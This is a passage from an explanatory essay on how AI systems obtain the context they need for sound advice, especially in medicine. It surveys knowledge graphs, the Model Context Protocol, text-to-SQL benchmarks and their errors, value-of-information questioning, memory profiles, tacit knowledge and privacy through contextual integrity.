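However, one of the winning methods used no graph. It applied the same procedure of partial answers to the original passages. Edge and colleagues counted the factual claims in the answers and found an average of 31 to 34 for every whole-collection method, against 25 to 27 for ordinary search. They found no significant difference between the methods with a graph and the one without, so most of the gain seems to come from covering the whole collection. The graph does reduce the text processed per question, since the top-level summaries took up less than 3% of the tokens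 in the original passages, but the podcast graph took 281 minutes to build.

### A common interface for agents

An agent may need a patient database, a drug graph and an appointment system for one task. Developers used to write separate connecting code for each combination of application and source. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections, which OpenAI and Google later adopted.

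Whoever runs the source sets up an MCP server, a program that sits between the source and the agent. The agent's application connects to the server and requests a list of tools. The server returns the name, plain-language description and inputs of each tool. A tool called get_lab_results, for example, might take a patient number and the name of a test. The application places these descriptions in the context window. When the model writes a call to the tool, the application passes the call to the server, which runs the query, and the application adds the result to the context window.

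This can avoid some translation errors, because the tool's developer can set the query in advance and make sure "eGFR" finds the right rows. The server can also check who is asking and withhold records they have no right to see. But MCP only standardises how an agent makes a request. Even if the connection works well, an agent that does not call get_lab_results will recommend a painkiller without the result.

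### Tests of database querying

The experiment people most often cite for the value of knowledge graphs in business is three years old. In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) took 13 tables from a standard insurance data model and wrote 43 questions, from simple lists of claims to calculations of total losses. GPT-4 answered each question in two ways. In one, it received the table definitions and wrote SQL. In the other, it received an ontology (a formal description of the business's concepts and how they connect) and wrote a query for a knowledge graph built over the same data. The researchers repeated the questions over several weeks and counted how often the result was right.

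| Questions | SQL on the tables | Query on the knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|
| All 43 | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Simple, few tables | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Complex, few tables | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Simple, five or more tables | 0% | 35.7% |
| Complex, five or more tables | 0% | 38.5% |

With SQL, the model invented column names, filtered on values that did not exist and joined tables wrongly. In one query it returned Claim_Identifier as the claim number instead of company_claim_number. It made that mistake because it lacked information about what the columns meant, not because of SQL itself, and the ontology supplied some of that information. Since the SQL version had no equivalent description, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the graph from the effect of a good explanation of the data. Sequeda and colleagues acknowledge that one could call the result predictable for this reason. They worked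 at data.world, the company whose platform ran the test.

Models have improved a lot since then, but scores depend heavily on the test. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) lists the main tests. Spider has 10,181 questions about 200 databases, BIRD uses larger databases, and Spider 2.0 has 632 problems from real business workflows. According to *Agentic Jackal* (2026), systems get over 90% right on Spider, around 73% on BIRD and roughly 21% on Spider 2.0. The last figure comes from a 2025 paper, so current systems probably do better. *Agentic Jackal* also reports a similar gap for JQL, the query language of the project-tracking software Jira. Models scored over 90% when the request was a literal version of the query, but below 30% when it was a paraphrase.

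Even a high score on these tests may be a poor guide to how well a system will work in a particular organisation. *Memory Architectures for Multi-Turn Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out that nearly all the questions in Spider and BIRD stand alone, while analysts mostly ask series of related questions, where one like "And last year?" makes sense only after the question before it. *GROUND* (2026) criticises the same tests for not directly assessing whether a query uses the company's approved definition of a measure, applies the filters the company requires, or keeps to the rows that the user may see. These are partly matters of situational context. If a regional manager and a finance director ask the same question about sales, the correct queries will differ because the two have different permissions.

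The scores are also in doubt. Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had an AI agent check the questions and reference queries in two widely used benchmarks, and SQL experts then reviewed what it flagged. They found errors in 52.8% of a 498-question subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 examples with public answers in a version of Spider 2.0. They counted ambiguous questions as errors, so the reference query was not wrong in every case. They then corrected 100 BIRD examples and retested 16 systems on them. One system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. Rankings on the corrected examples correlated only weakly with rankings on the originals (0.32).

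Two of the faulty examples show how experts can get a query wrong. The reference query for a question about enrolment in grades 1 to 12 used a "K-12" column, which includes kindergarten. Another question asked for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, but its reference query swapped the two numbers, which moves the search from the Persian Gulf to northern Ukraine. Either query could run without an error message. If the people who write the answer keys make such mistakes, models and ordinary users probably will too.

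### Tests of graphs against plain retrieval

In *When to use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared plain retrieval with seven graph methods on two collections, old novels and medical guidelines. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. The table gives accuracy out of 100 for plain retrieval and two of the graph methods.

| Method | Novels, fact lookup | Novels, complex reasoning | Guidelines, fact lookup | Guidelines, complex reasoning |
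|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval with a reranker | 60.9 | 42.9 | 64.7 | 58.6 |
| HippoRAG2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 66.3 | 62.0 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 49.3 | 50.9 | 38.6 | 47.0 |

Plain retrieval matched or beat nearly all the graph methods when the answer was a single fact. When the model had to connect several facts, the best graph methods did better, by about ten points on the novels but only three on the guidelines. HippoRAG2, which ranks nodes by a form of PageRank, used about 1,000 tokens per question, compared with about 900 for plain retrieval. Microsoft's system used about 39,000 in the mode that uses fewer tokens. Its weak results on fact lookup are not surprising, since Edge and colleagues designed it for questions about whole collections.

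Some of the larger wins in earlier papers came from the way researchers scored them. Zeng and colleagues found that language models acting as judges favor longer answers and whichever answer comes first. When a judge compared two sets of answers from the same method, changing the order could shift the win rates by more than 30 points. LightRAG beat plain retrieval by 72% to 28% in the usual kind of evaluation, but plain retrieval came out slightly ahead after Zeng and colleagues judged each pair in both orders and evened out the lengths. FastGraphRAG kept an advantage, mostly of less than ten points. These biases could also have inflated the win rates that Edge and colleagues reported. Their count of claims does not depend on answer order, though longer answers will tend to contain more claims.

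A graph may also matter less when an agent can search repeatedly, because the agent can use one fact to look for the next. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, tested this by giving the same agents either plain retrieval or one of five graph methods, with the same underlying model and limits on retrieval. Repeated searching substantially improved plain retrieval and narrowed its gap with the graph methods, especially for agents trained to search. Graphs kept an advantage on complex questions that required several linked facts, and agents behaved more consistently when using them. Fan and colleagues conclude that these advantages can make a graph worth building if it is used for enough questions.

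The graph tests mostly concern general knowledge in text. They provide little evidence on whether a graph of one person's circumstances would lead to better advice for that person.

### Rules for actions

A structured source can also specify which actions are possible. Agents often act through web APIs, which let one program request data or actions from another over the internet. An API's specification lists the types of request it accepts, called endpoints, and the parameters each one takes. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) tested whether retrieving parts of the specification helps models write correct calls. They gave 24 open models 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack, such as saving a project as a public template.

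When the models had to write the whole call, retrieval more than doubled the average rate of correct calls, to 22%. It made almost no difference on average when the task already supplied the endpoint, or on 28 tasks taken from real code. The search included the right endpoint among its five results in 95% of tasks, and retrieval reduced the number of invented endpoints by 82%.

Most models also started to add valid parameters that the task did not need, which limited the gains. For example, every Asana endpoint accepts an optional parameter called opt_pretty, which makes responses easier for a developer to read. It therefore appeared in every description that the search returned, and the models used it often. Maninger and colleagues suspect that models treat retrieved text as guidance on what to include. An exact and up-to-date source can therefore introduce new errors, since a model may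 use a fact just because it is there.

The researchers also used the specification to restrict what the model could write. In constrained decoding, software checks each possible next token and sets its probability to zero if it would break the specification. This eliminated invented endpoints and parameters, and raised the average share of correct calls to 28% for whole calls and 57% when the task supplied the endpoint. Most whole calls were still wrong or failed to run, because a request can follow the specification without being the one the user wants. The open models were old by 2026 standards, and GPT-4o got 58% of whole calls right without any help, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The study doesn't settle whether newer models still add unneeded parameters.

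### What an empty field means

An empty allergy field in a patient's record may mean that the patient has no allergies, or that nobody asked. There are two standard ways to read it. Under the closed-world reading, anything missing from the database is false, so the patient has no allergies and can have penicillin. Under the open-world reading, anything missing is unknown, so somebody should ask before prescribing penicillin.

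A model that translates questions into SQL can pick one of these readings without anyone noticing. Suppose a table has three patients:

| Patient | Allergy field |
|---|---|
| Ana | penicillin |
| Ben | none known |
| Cal | (empty) |

A user asks which patients are not allergic to penicillin. One query selects patients whose allergy field is different from "penicillin". It returns only Ben, because Cal's field is empty, and SQL treats a comparison with an empty field as neither true nor false and leaves the row out. Another query starts with all patients and removes those whose field contains "penicillin". It returns Ben and Cal. Both are reasonable translations of the question, but the second puts Cal on a list of people who can safely take the drug.

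The closed-world reading is sometimes right, either because the record is complete or because the record itself settles the matter. If an airline's timetable shows no flight to Oslo on Sunday, there isn't one, and if an employee is not on an access list, the employee has no access. An allergy, however, exists whether or not anyone has recorded it. How the data will be used also matters. Fadlallah, Mubrarak and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Retrieval Framework for Autonomous Context-Aware Data Quality Assessment*, point out that data can be good enough for exploratory analysis but not for a safety-critical decision. For example, an empty allergy field does no harm in a count of last month's appointments.

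Li and colleagues object that knowledge graphs "often struggle when key inputs are missing" or are only weakly linked to the rest. They would prefer models that learn to combine whatever data are available, without a fixed scheme of entities and links. Such a model could use laboratory values and clinical notes when there are no tissue images. They offer this as a vision for future systems and report no experiment comparing it with a graph.

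Defenders of structured records can reply that a record can at least mark something as unknown. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, has separate codes for "not asked", "asked but unknown" and "asked but declined". If a passage of text doesn't mention allergies, a model can't tell from the passage whether any of these applies.

Suppose 100 patients have an empty allergy field. Staff asked 60 of them, who had no allergies, and never asked the other 40, of whom 4 are allergic to penicillin. Under the closed-world reading, all 100 can be given penicillin, including the 4 who are allergic. Under the open-world reading, nobody is cleared, so staff have to ask all 100. If staff had entered the codes "no known allergies" for the 60 and "not asked" for the 40, they would need to ask only those 40, and could still find the 4 with allergies before anyone prescribed the drug.

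This reply covers only missing facts that have a field in the record. A typical record has a field for allergies but none for a partner's stroke, so it would not have shown Ms. Davis's first doctor that this fact was missing. And a "not asked" code prevents harm only if the model or its user then asks the question.

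## The view that the model should find out what it lacks

Whether the model uses documents or records, someone has to decide in advance what it can look up, and there is no obvious limit to the circumstances that could matter. Some researchers therefore want the model to do part of this work while it is answering, by recognising what kind of situation it is in, adjusting to it, and asking about anything important that is missing.

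Good professionals already look for the information they lack. Maximin Lange, who has tested language models on medical cases with colleagues at King's College London and MIT, told the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave fluent recommendations for patients whose context was absent from their training. The models attached the same confidence score to these recommendations as to those for textbook cases, where a thoughtful clinician would have asked for more information. *AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) describes an MIT framework that tries to change this by flagging when a model is more certain than the evidence justifies and then suggesting a specific test or a specialist.

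### Context switching

Li and colleagues, whose definition of contextual error appeared earlier, want models to be capable of "context switching", which means adjusting their reasoning during use, without retraining, when the specialty, patient population, setting or available data changes. The model applies its existing knowledge differently. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays in a specialist hospital would adapt to a clinic with less data, and one trained on adult heart disease would adjust its reasoning for children.

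The right decision can also depend on where it is made. The World Health Organization recommends isoniazid, a drug that prevents tuberculosis, for people with HIV in areas where tuberculosis is common. Doctors still disagree about when to start it, partly because some patients stop taking it and resistance can develop. A model that has only the guideline lacks the local rate of tuberculosis and information about what local clinics can provide.

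Li and colleagues suggest several ways to build such a system. In one, a coordinating agent looks at the question, the user's role and the data available, then passes parts of the task to specialised agents. The system's behaviour changes with the agents it uses, although no single agent changes how it reasons. In another, developers train a reasoning model with rewards that encourage it to revise its conclusions when a new symptom appears.

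They name three requirements:

- **Data.** Patient data and medical knowledge must carry information about the setting they come from, including local guidelines and ways of working. Developers would need local experts to help collect it.
- **Architecture.** The model must detect a change of context while in use and respond to it, for instance by relying on different data when the usual kind is missing.
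- **Evaluation.** Tests must vary the setting, and some should need a combination of data that the model never met in training. For patients who miss referrals, one proposed measure is whether they turn up to later appointments.

Li and colleagues object that retrieval works only if the collection contains good data on the relevant context. Good data on marginalised groups, poor regions and speakers of less common languages is often hard to get. If all the guidance in a collection comes from large city hospitals, a search on behalf of a rural clinic will return guidance for those hospitals. Li and colleagues suggest that a model could instead combine pieces of indirectly related information.

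The objection also applies to their own proposal, because somebody has to collect the regionally representative data the model would learn from. Their article is a perspective piece and does not test whether a model can make up for the shortage by reasoning from related cases.

Adapting to a circumstance also requires knowing about it. For the patient who has not followed up a cancer referral, Li and colleagues propose a chatbot that monitors symptoms at home and shares the conversations with the medical team. This could help a patient who lives far away, but not one who needs childcare during appointments. Someone has to find out which obstacle this patient faces before choosing the help.

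### Choosing the next question

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the value-of-information calculation into a procedure for deciding whether to ask or act. The model first gives a probability to each situation the user might be in. For each question it could ask, it estimates how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the probabilities. Software then works out each question's value of information and subtracts a fixed amount for the user's time and effort. If any result is above zero, the model asks the question with the highest result and repeats the process. Otherwise, it acts.

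In the painkiller example, asking about kidney disease was worth 0.41, more than the 0.05 deducted for each question, so the model should ask. But this calculation depends on the model's own probabilities. A model that estimated the chance of kidney disease at 0.1% instead of 2% would calculate the question's value as about 0.02 and recommend ibuprofen without asking. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate in a game of guessing animals but less accurate in medical diagnosis.

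They tested the method on flight booking, online shopping and a guessing game in which the right animal was worth 1 point and the right diagnosis 10. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. These are the scores for the guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model:

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Weighing value against cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
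| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the new method did worse than asking nothing, which was the best alternative. This should not happen on average if the model's estimates are accurate, because the rule allows a question only when its expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

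*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes authorisation among the things that an answer to an agent's question can change. An agent may be certain what a user wants and still need to ask, because it has no right to act until someone with authority agrees.

Other methods choose the question that should reduce uncertainty most. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 for choosing experiments:

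gain(q) = H(answer) − average over possible targets of H(answer, given the target)

The target is whatever the model is trying to learn. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 1 bit for a yes-no question with equally likely answers and 0 when the answer is certain. In the paper's example, a model tries to identify a man born in the 20th century. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80, because the candidates split fairly evenly and the answer is usually clear once you know who the person is. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because for most candidates the answer would be a guess even if you knew who he was.

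The researchers tested this method on the game 20 Questions, with a language model giving the answers. It raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask good questions. With GPT-4o guessing animals, the rate rose from 45% to 93%. Much of the gain depended on a step that checks each candidate against the answers so far. Without that step, GPT-4o succeeded only 25% of the time. It had all the earlier answers in its context window but often failed to use them, proposing candidates they had already ruled out.

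Information gain also doesn't account for what is at stake. Suppose a model is choosing questions to build a general profile of someone who needs a painkiller. If people are evenly split between tablets and capsules, asking which they prefer gains 1 bit. Asking about kidney disease gains only 0.14 bits, because 98% of people will say no. Ranking by information gain would put the tablet question first, although only the kidney question can prevent harm. A designer can instead measure the information gained about which drug is best, which reduces the gain from the tablet question to zero. But this measure still gives a dangerous mistake no more weight than a trivial one.

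Both methods use closed questions, with yes-no or multiple-choice answers, because the calculations need a list of possible answers. Ms. Davis's second doctor asked her an open question, why she was having trouble, and her partner's stroke would probably not have been on anyone's list. Such a question is useful because it can bring out an answer nobody listed, but that also makes its value hard to estimate in advance.

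### The burden on the user

People use an assistant to save effort, and they will soon stop using one that answers every request with a questionnaire. Dong and colleagues reply that the model should take this burden into account and ask only when the answer is worth the user's trouble. This is right in principle, but somebody still has to decide how much of a burden each question is. Dong and colleagues treat every question as equally burdensome, and acknowledge that measuring the real burden is an open problem. The tenth question is presumably more annoying than the first, and a question about mental health is more of a burden than one about shirt size. Dong and colleagues add that users should always be able to decline a question.

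A fixed penalty for each question can also stop the model from asking about things that are worth asking about together. Suppose ten rare conditions each make ibuprofen dangerous, and asking about any one of them is worth 0.03 but carries a penalty of 0.05. The model will ask about none of them, although together the answers are worth about 0.3. A pharmacist avoids this problem by asking whether you have any medical conditions, which covers all ten in one question.

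Another way to spare users questions is to wait until something goes wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent asks a question only after a tool call fails because information is missing, and only if the answer should make the user's goal clearer. This works for a booking with no date, but it helps less with contextual errors, which often cause no failure. For example, an order for ibuprofen goes through even if the buyer has kidney disease.

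### Memory and profiles

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can avoid asking the same thing twice. It can also supply facts that the user would never think to mention. If Ms. Davis had asked an assistant about caring for someone after a stroke, and a month later asked it about her blood sugar, it could have used a stored note to connect the two.

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes how such systems work. A model extracts facts from each conversation, saves them as short written entries, and updates or deletes entries as new information arrives. When the user asks something, the system retrieves the entries that seem relevant. A user profile is a condensed version of these entries, covering things like the person's job, health and preferences.

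Each step can distort a fact. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their earlier dislike, and the system records that they dislike parrots. In another, the assistant wrongly recalls that the user's friends are Linda and Mark. The user refers to Linda and Joseph, but the system saves Mark, storing the assistant's mistake as a fact about the user. Chen and colleagues found that errors build up during extraction and updating and then carry through to the answers.

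Condensing a long history causes a different kind of loss. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) separately measures how many of the user's facts a system saves and how many of the saved entries are correct. If a user mentions 20 facts and the system saves 8 of them correctly, everything in memory is correct, but 60% of the facts are missing. Which facts matter depends on the decision, so a model writing a summary today has to guess what somebody will need to decide next year.

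### Facts that expire

Profiles also go out of date, often without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. The second remark does not mention cycling, but an assistant that then recommends a cycle route has missed its obvious implication. Similarity search makes the mistake more likely, because a question about commuting resembles the old message about cycling more than the new one about the leg.

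The researchers wrote 400 cases like this and hid each pair of remarks in a long history of unrelated conversations. They tested each case in three ways, with a direct question about whether the old fact still held, a request that assumed it did, and an ordinary request, such as for a commuting plan, where a good answer depended on the change. The best system got 55.2% right overall. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so recent, large models had the problem too. Systems often retrieved the newer remark but failed to act on it.

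Defenders of memory can reply that the system should do this work when it saves a fact. When the user mentions the broken leg, it would look for entries that the injury affects and mark the cycling commute as suspended. Chao and colleagues built a prototype along these lines and call the direction promising. A simpler precaution is to date every entry and confirm old ones with the user before relying on them, through a quick question such as "Are you still cycling to work?" The system still has to identify which entries are likely to expire, since a blood group stays the same for life and a broken leg usually heals in months.

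### Circumstances the model has inferred

Much of what a system stores about a person is its own interpretation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Dash found that 84% were directly grounded in what users had said. The remaining 16% are not necessarily wrong, but less evidence supports them.

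Even a reasonable inference can be mistaken. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who has said they are used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat. The researchers take this to show that the user no longer lives in Portland. That is likely, but the user could be on holiday. If so, an assistant that had changed the home address in its records would give wrong answers about tax, doctors and deliveries until somebody noticed. A wrong inference about the patient who missed appointments could do more harm. A model that assumes a transport problem may arrange a taxi for someone who is staying away because they fear the diagnosis.

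The reply is that a model which infers nothing still makes an assumption, because it answers as if the user were a typical person. A model can instead check an inference by asking the user. "Have you moved?" is quick to answer, and the model then no longer has to guess. Systems can also keep the user's original words with each entry and let users see and correct what is stored. This helps with the entries that users check, but nearly all entries are created automatically, so many people probably don't know what theirs contain. Sensitive entries can cause embarrassment or worse even when they are accurate.

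### Context engineering

Questions, memories, search results and instructions share the limited space of the context window. Deciding what goes in at each step is called context engineering. Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, defines it as designing and managing the whole informational environment in which an agent makes decisions. It matters most for agents because they fill their own windows as they work. A long reply from a bank's software at step 3 of a 50-step task can stay in the window until the end, even if it is no longer relevant. By step 47, the window may hold dozens of old results, and the model may act on information that is out of date.

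Vishnyakova proposes five criteria for good context: relevance, sufficiency, isolation, economy and provenance. Isolation means that information meant for one agent does not affect another's decisions, and provenance means that the system records where each piece of information came from. She drew the criteria partly from technology companies' own material and partly from her experience building one system, so they are closer to professional advice than to tested findings.

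They can also conflict. Suppose one agent reviews a patient's history and another writes prescriptions. Economy and isolation are both reasons to give the second agent only the complaint and the list of available drugs. But if the first agent does not pass on the kidney disease, the second will prescribe ibuprofen, even though the system had the information. Passing on the full history prevents this but fills the window with material that the second agent mostly does not need, and long inputs can worsen its performance. A designer usually decides in advance what the first agent should pass on, so even a system meant to find things out for itself depends on the designer's guess about which facts will matter.

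## The view that some context cannot be supplied as data

Documents, records and questions can only supply facts that someone is able to put into words and willing to share. People who hold a fourth view think many of the facts that decide a case do not meet these conditions. People know things they cannot state, much that matters is never recorded, and some facts should not be passed on. They conclude that a person who knows the case should make the decision, with a model as an adviser at most.

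### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell, and he called this kind of knowledge tacit. You can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but you couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi also used the example of cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, and physics gives a rule for how sharply to turn at each speed. Hardly any cyclist knows the rule, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride.

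Professional judgement may also depend on context that cannot be supplied as data. A nurse who has visited a man at home for years may sense that he is no longer coping before she can point to anything in particular. At that point, she could not tell an AI assistant what had changed, even if it asked.

The clinicians Weir and colleagues interviewed valued vivid details, such as a note that a patient "crawled to the mailbox every day to get his mail". A mobility score would record that he could hardly walk, but the note also suggests that he was determined and had little help. However, a model can read the note, so the example is stronger evidence against fixed fields than against data in general.

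### The qualification problem

Even when people can state each piece of relevant context, the list may have no end. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, illustrated this difficulty, known as the qualification problem, in 1980 with a rowing boat. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that anyone with a boat can cross the river. The rule fails if the boat leaks, or if the oars are missing, broken or the wrong size for the rowlocks. The programmer can add a condition for each exception, but somebody can always think of another, so a program that had to rule out every one could never conclude that anyone can cross.

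McCarthy's solution was to let the program assume that nothing is wrong unless it has evidence to the contrary. In a notation he used later, the rule becomes:

boat(x) and not abnormal(x) → someone can cross in x

The program assumes that as few things are abnormal as its facts allow. Given only the fact that there is a boat, it concludes that crossing is possible. If someone adds that the boat leaks, and the program has a rule that leaking boats are abnormal, it withdraws the conclusion. But this handles only exceptions that somebody has written a rule for, so a program with no rule about swans will still conclude that crossing is possible when an angry swan is sitting in the boat.

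Medical guidelines have the same difficulty. More insulin is a sensible response to rising blood sugar unless the patient is not taking the insulin she has, a broken fridge has spoiled it, or something else has happened that no guideline mentions. Ms. Davis, whose partner had had a stroke, was one such exception.

### Dreyfus on relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that a longer list of facts would not help. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he used the example of betting on a horse race. A program could use the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but the deciding fact might be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A human expert does not know every such fact either, but can recognize that one matters when they come across it.

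To match this, a program would need a large store of knowledge about allergies, quarrels and everything else that could affect a race, and a way to find the part that bears on this one. If it used rules to pick out relevant facts, it would need more rules to tell it when those rules applied, and so on without end. Dreyfus believed that people avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, with bodies, needs and purposes that make some things stand out, and so never start from a neutral list of facts.

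An obvious fact can also get too much weight. Weir and colleagues describe a young man in a wheelchair whom clinicians wanted to admit to a drug rehabilitation unit. The unit's nurses were reluctant because they assumed he would need a lot of care, but he had looked after himself for years. His living arrangements mattered to this decision only because of the nurses' assumption, which a form's designer would probably not have foreseen. Weir and colleagues call the relevance of contextual information "highly idiosyncratic" and doubt that simple structured data can capture it, though their evidence is 17 interviews at one hospital.

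### What training changed

McCarthy and Dreyfus were writing about programs that followed rules that people typed in. Language models learn from huge amounts of text instead, and they handle many exceptions that nobody listed. A current model would very probably point out the problem with the swan.

Some evidence of this change comes from a test that Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed in 2012. It uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the program has to say what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, not far above guessing, but by 2020 language models were getting about 90%. Some of the gain may have come from word associations that gave the answer away.

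Training also weakens the argument that people draw from Polanyi about tacit knowledge, at least for general skills. Nobody can explain how they recognise a face, yet programs have learned to do it from millions of labelled photographs. A skill that people cannot put into words may still be learnable from enough examples. The nurse's general skill might be learnable from thousands of similar visits. But her sense that one particular man is not coping comes from years of seeing him, and no dataset contains those visits, so tacit knowledge of a particular case remains a real obstacle.

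Dreyfus's regress argument is also much weaker now, because a trained model needs no explicit rules of relevance. In a 1992 edition of his book, he accepted that neural networks avoid such rules, but doubted that networks without humanlike bodies and needs would generalise as people do. Models still miss some implications that people find obvious. In the test by Chao and colleagues described in the previous section, systems often retrieved the remark about a broken leg but failed to act on it.

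Even a model that recognised perfectly what matters would still be limited by what information reaches it. Someone has to mention goldenrod before the model can recognise that it matters, while a person at the racecourse can see it growing beside the track. Cameras and other sensors could ease this limit.

### Facts that nobody writes down

How well older patients manage daily life affects their prognosis and can influence decisions such as whether to admit them to intensive care. In *Functional assessment of older patients in the emergency department*, Rodríguez-Molinero, López-Diéguez and colleagues (2006) studied 101 frail older patients at four Spanish hospitals. Of the emergency records, 75% contained nothing about daily functioning, and only 9% covered two or more basic activities, such as washing, dressing or eating.

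The researchers also asked the doctor responsible for each patient, and compared the doctor's account with that of someone who knew the patient, usually a relative. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree about 80% of patients and would agree about 60% by chance, kappa is 0.5. The doctors scored 0.47 on a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements. When a doctor thought a patient needed help with dressing, the relative confirmed it only 47% of the time. So the doctors often didn't know the facts missing from the record either. Agreement rose to 0.82 where the record mentioned at least two activities, but there were only nine such patients, and doctors who knew more may have written more.

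Doctors may also record a patient's preferences instead of the patient's context. When the 18 Dutch specialists in *On paper it was a surgical success* gave examples of why context matters, 11 of their 45 examples were about preferences. One was about a woman who did not want to be resuscitated, with no mention of the circumstances behind her wish.

In another case from the same interviews, a fairly young man with cancer chose surgery and a permanent stoma (an opening in the abdomen for waste) over chemotherapy and radiotherapy that might have spared him both. His 16-year-old son had died a few months earlier, and he wanted to be finished with hospitals so that he could grieve. An entry reading "declines chemotherapy" would be accurate, but a model could not infer from it that he would probably refuse a long series of check-ups as well, or that he might choose differently in a few years.

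Staff who learn about a patient's circumstances may have nowhere to record them. For *Factors impacting the delivery of contextualized care in serious illness*, Modderkolk, Schoon and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 20 Dutch hospital staff, who complained that nursing and medical notes were separate and that they did not know where to put this information. Some avoided asking in depth because they feared uncovering problems they had no time or authority to deal with. Most of the barriers came from the way hospitals work, but the participants were unusually interested in contextualized care and may have been more willing than their colleagues to provide it.

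When context is missing for practical reasons, defenders of structured records would add fields for it. *Impact of data source and time reference of functional status* describes a hospital that added checkboxes for daily functioning to its records, after which only 1.1% lacked the information. The records agreed fairly well with patient interviews on how patients had managed before admission (kappa 0.64) but poorly on how they were managing on arrival (0.28).

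Clinics for US veterans went further and prompted nurses to fill in the boxes. *Bringing functional status into a big data world* compared the results with telephone interviews. When the data marked someone as needing help with a basic activity, the entry was right 87% of the time. But the data identified only 45% of the people who needed such help, so the rest would look independent to a model reading the record. A wrong entry of this kind may be worse than an empty field, because it gives nobody a reason to ask whether the person needs help.

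### Recording the consultation

A newer remedy is to record everything the patient and doctor say with an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and uses a language model to draft the note. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes and rated the scribe's notes more thorough than the clinicians' (4.6 out of 5 against 3.9) but slightly less accurate (4.7 against 4.8). *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* argues that a faithful transcript captures the doctor's reasoning and the patient's preferences more directly than a note does.

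Other results are less encouraging. According to *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the scribe's notes were longer than doctors' notes in most sections but had more substance in only two, and gave fewer details about symptoms. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites a study in which several products omitted or misstated an average of 26% of the key clinical facts.

For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors near Toronto in late 2024, and 14 said that ambient scribes missed information nobody had said aloud. One doctor had talked with a patient about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. The reason for the visit was the patient's metastatic cancer, but both of them knew about it and neither mentioned it, so it wasn't in the note. The same doctor described feeling a patient's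 lump, saying only that it needed further investigation, and later writing down how worrying it was. Patients also point and say "it hurts here", so some doctors have started naming the body part aloud for the microphone.

Much of this seems fixable. The cancer was presumably in the patient's file, which the software could read, and a camera could see where a patient is pointing. The effect of recording on what patients say is harder to fix. Seven of the 17 doctors thought that some patients held back because of the scribe. One man asked his doctor to turn it off even after the doctor promised to delete the recording. The doctor had the impression that the man did not want anyone else to form an opinion of him.

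### Contextual integrity

The man's objection fits contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, set out in 2004. Under this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the norms of the setting where people shared it, not that it stays secret. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information is shared, such as in confidence or because the law requires it.

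Changing one or two of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Here are four flows of the same fact, that Ms. Davis's partner has had a stroke. The last three are invented.

| Sender | Recipient | Terms | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Davis | Her doctor | In confidence, for her treatment | Yes |
| Her doctor | A diabetes nurse on the same team | In confidence, for her treatment | Yes |
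| Her doctor | Her employer | Without asking her | No |
| Her AI assistant | Her employer | Added to a request for a day off, without asking her | No |

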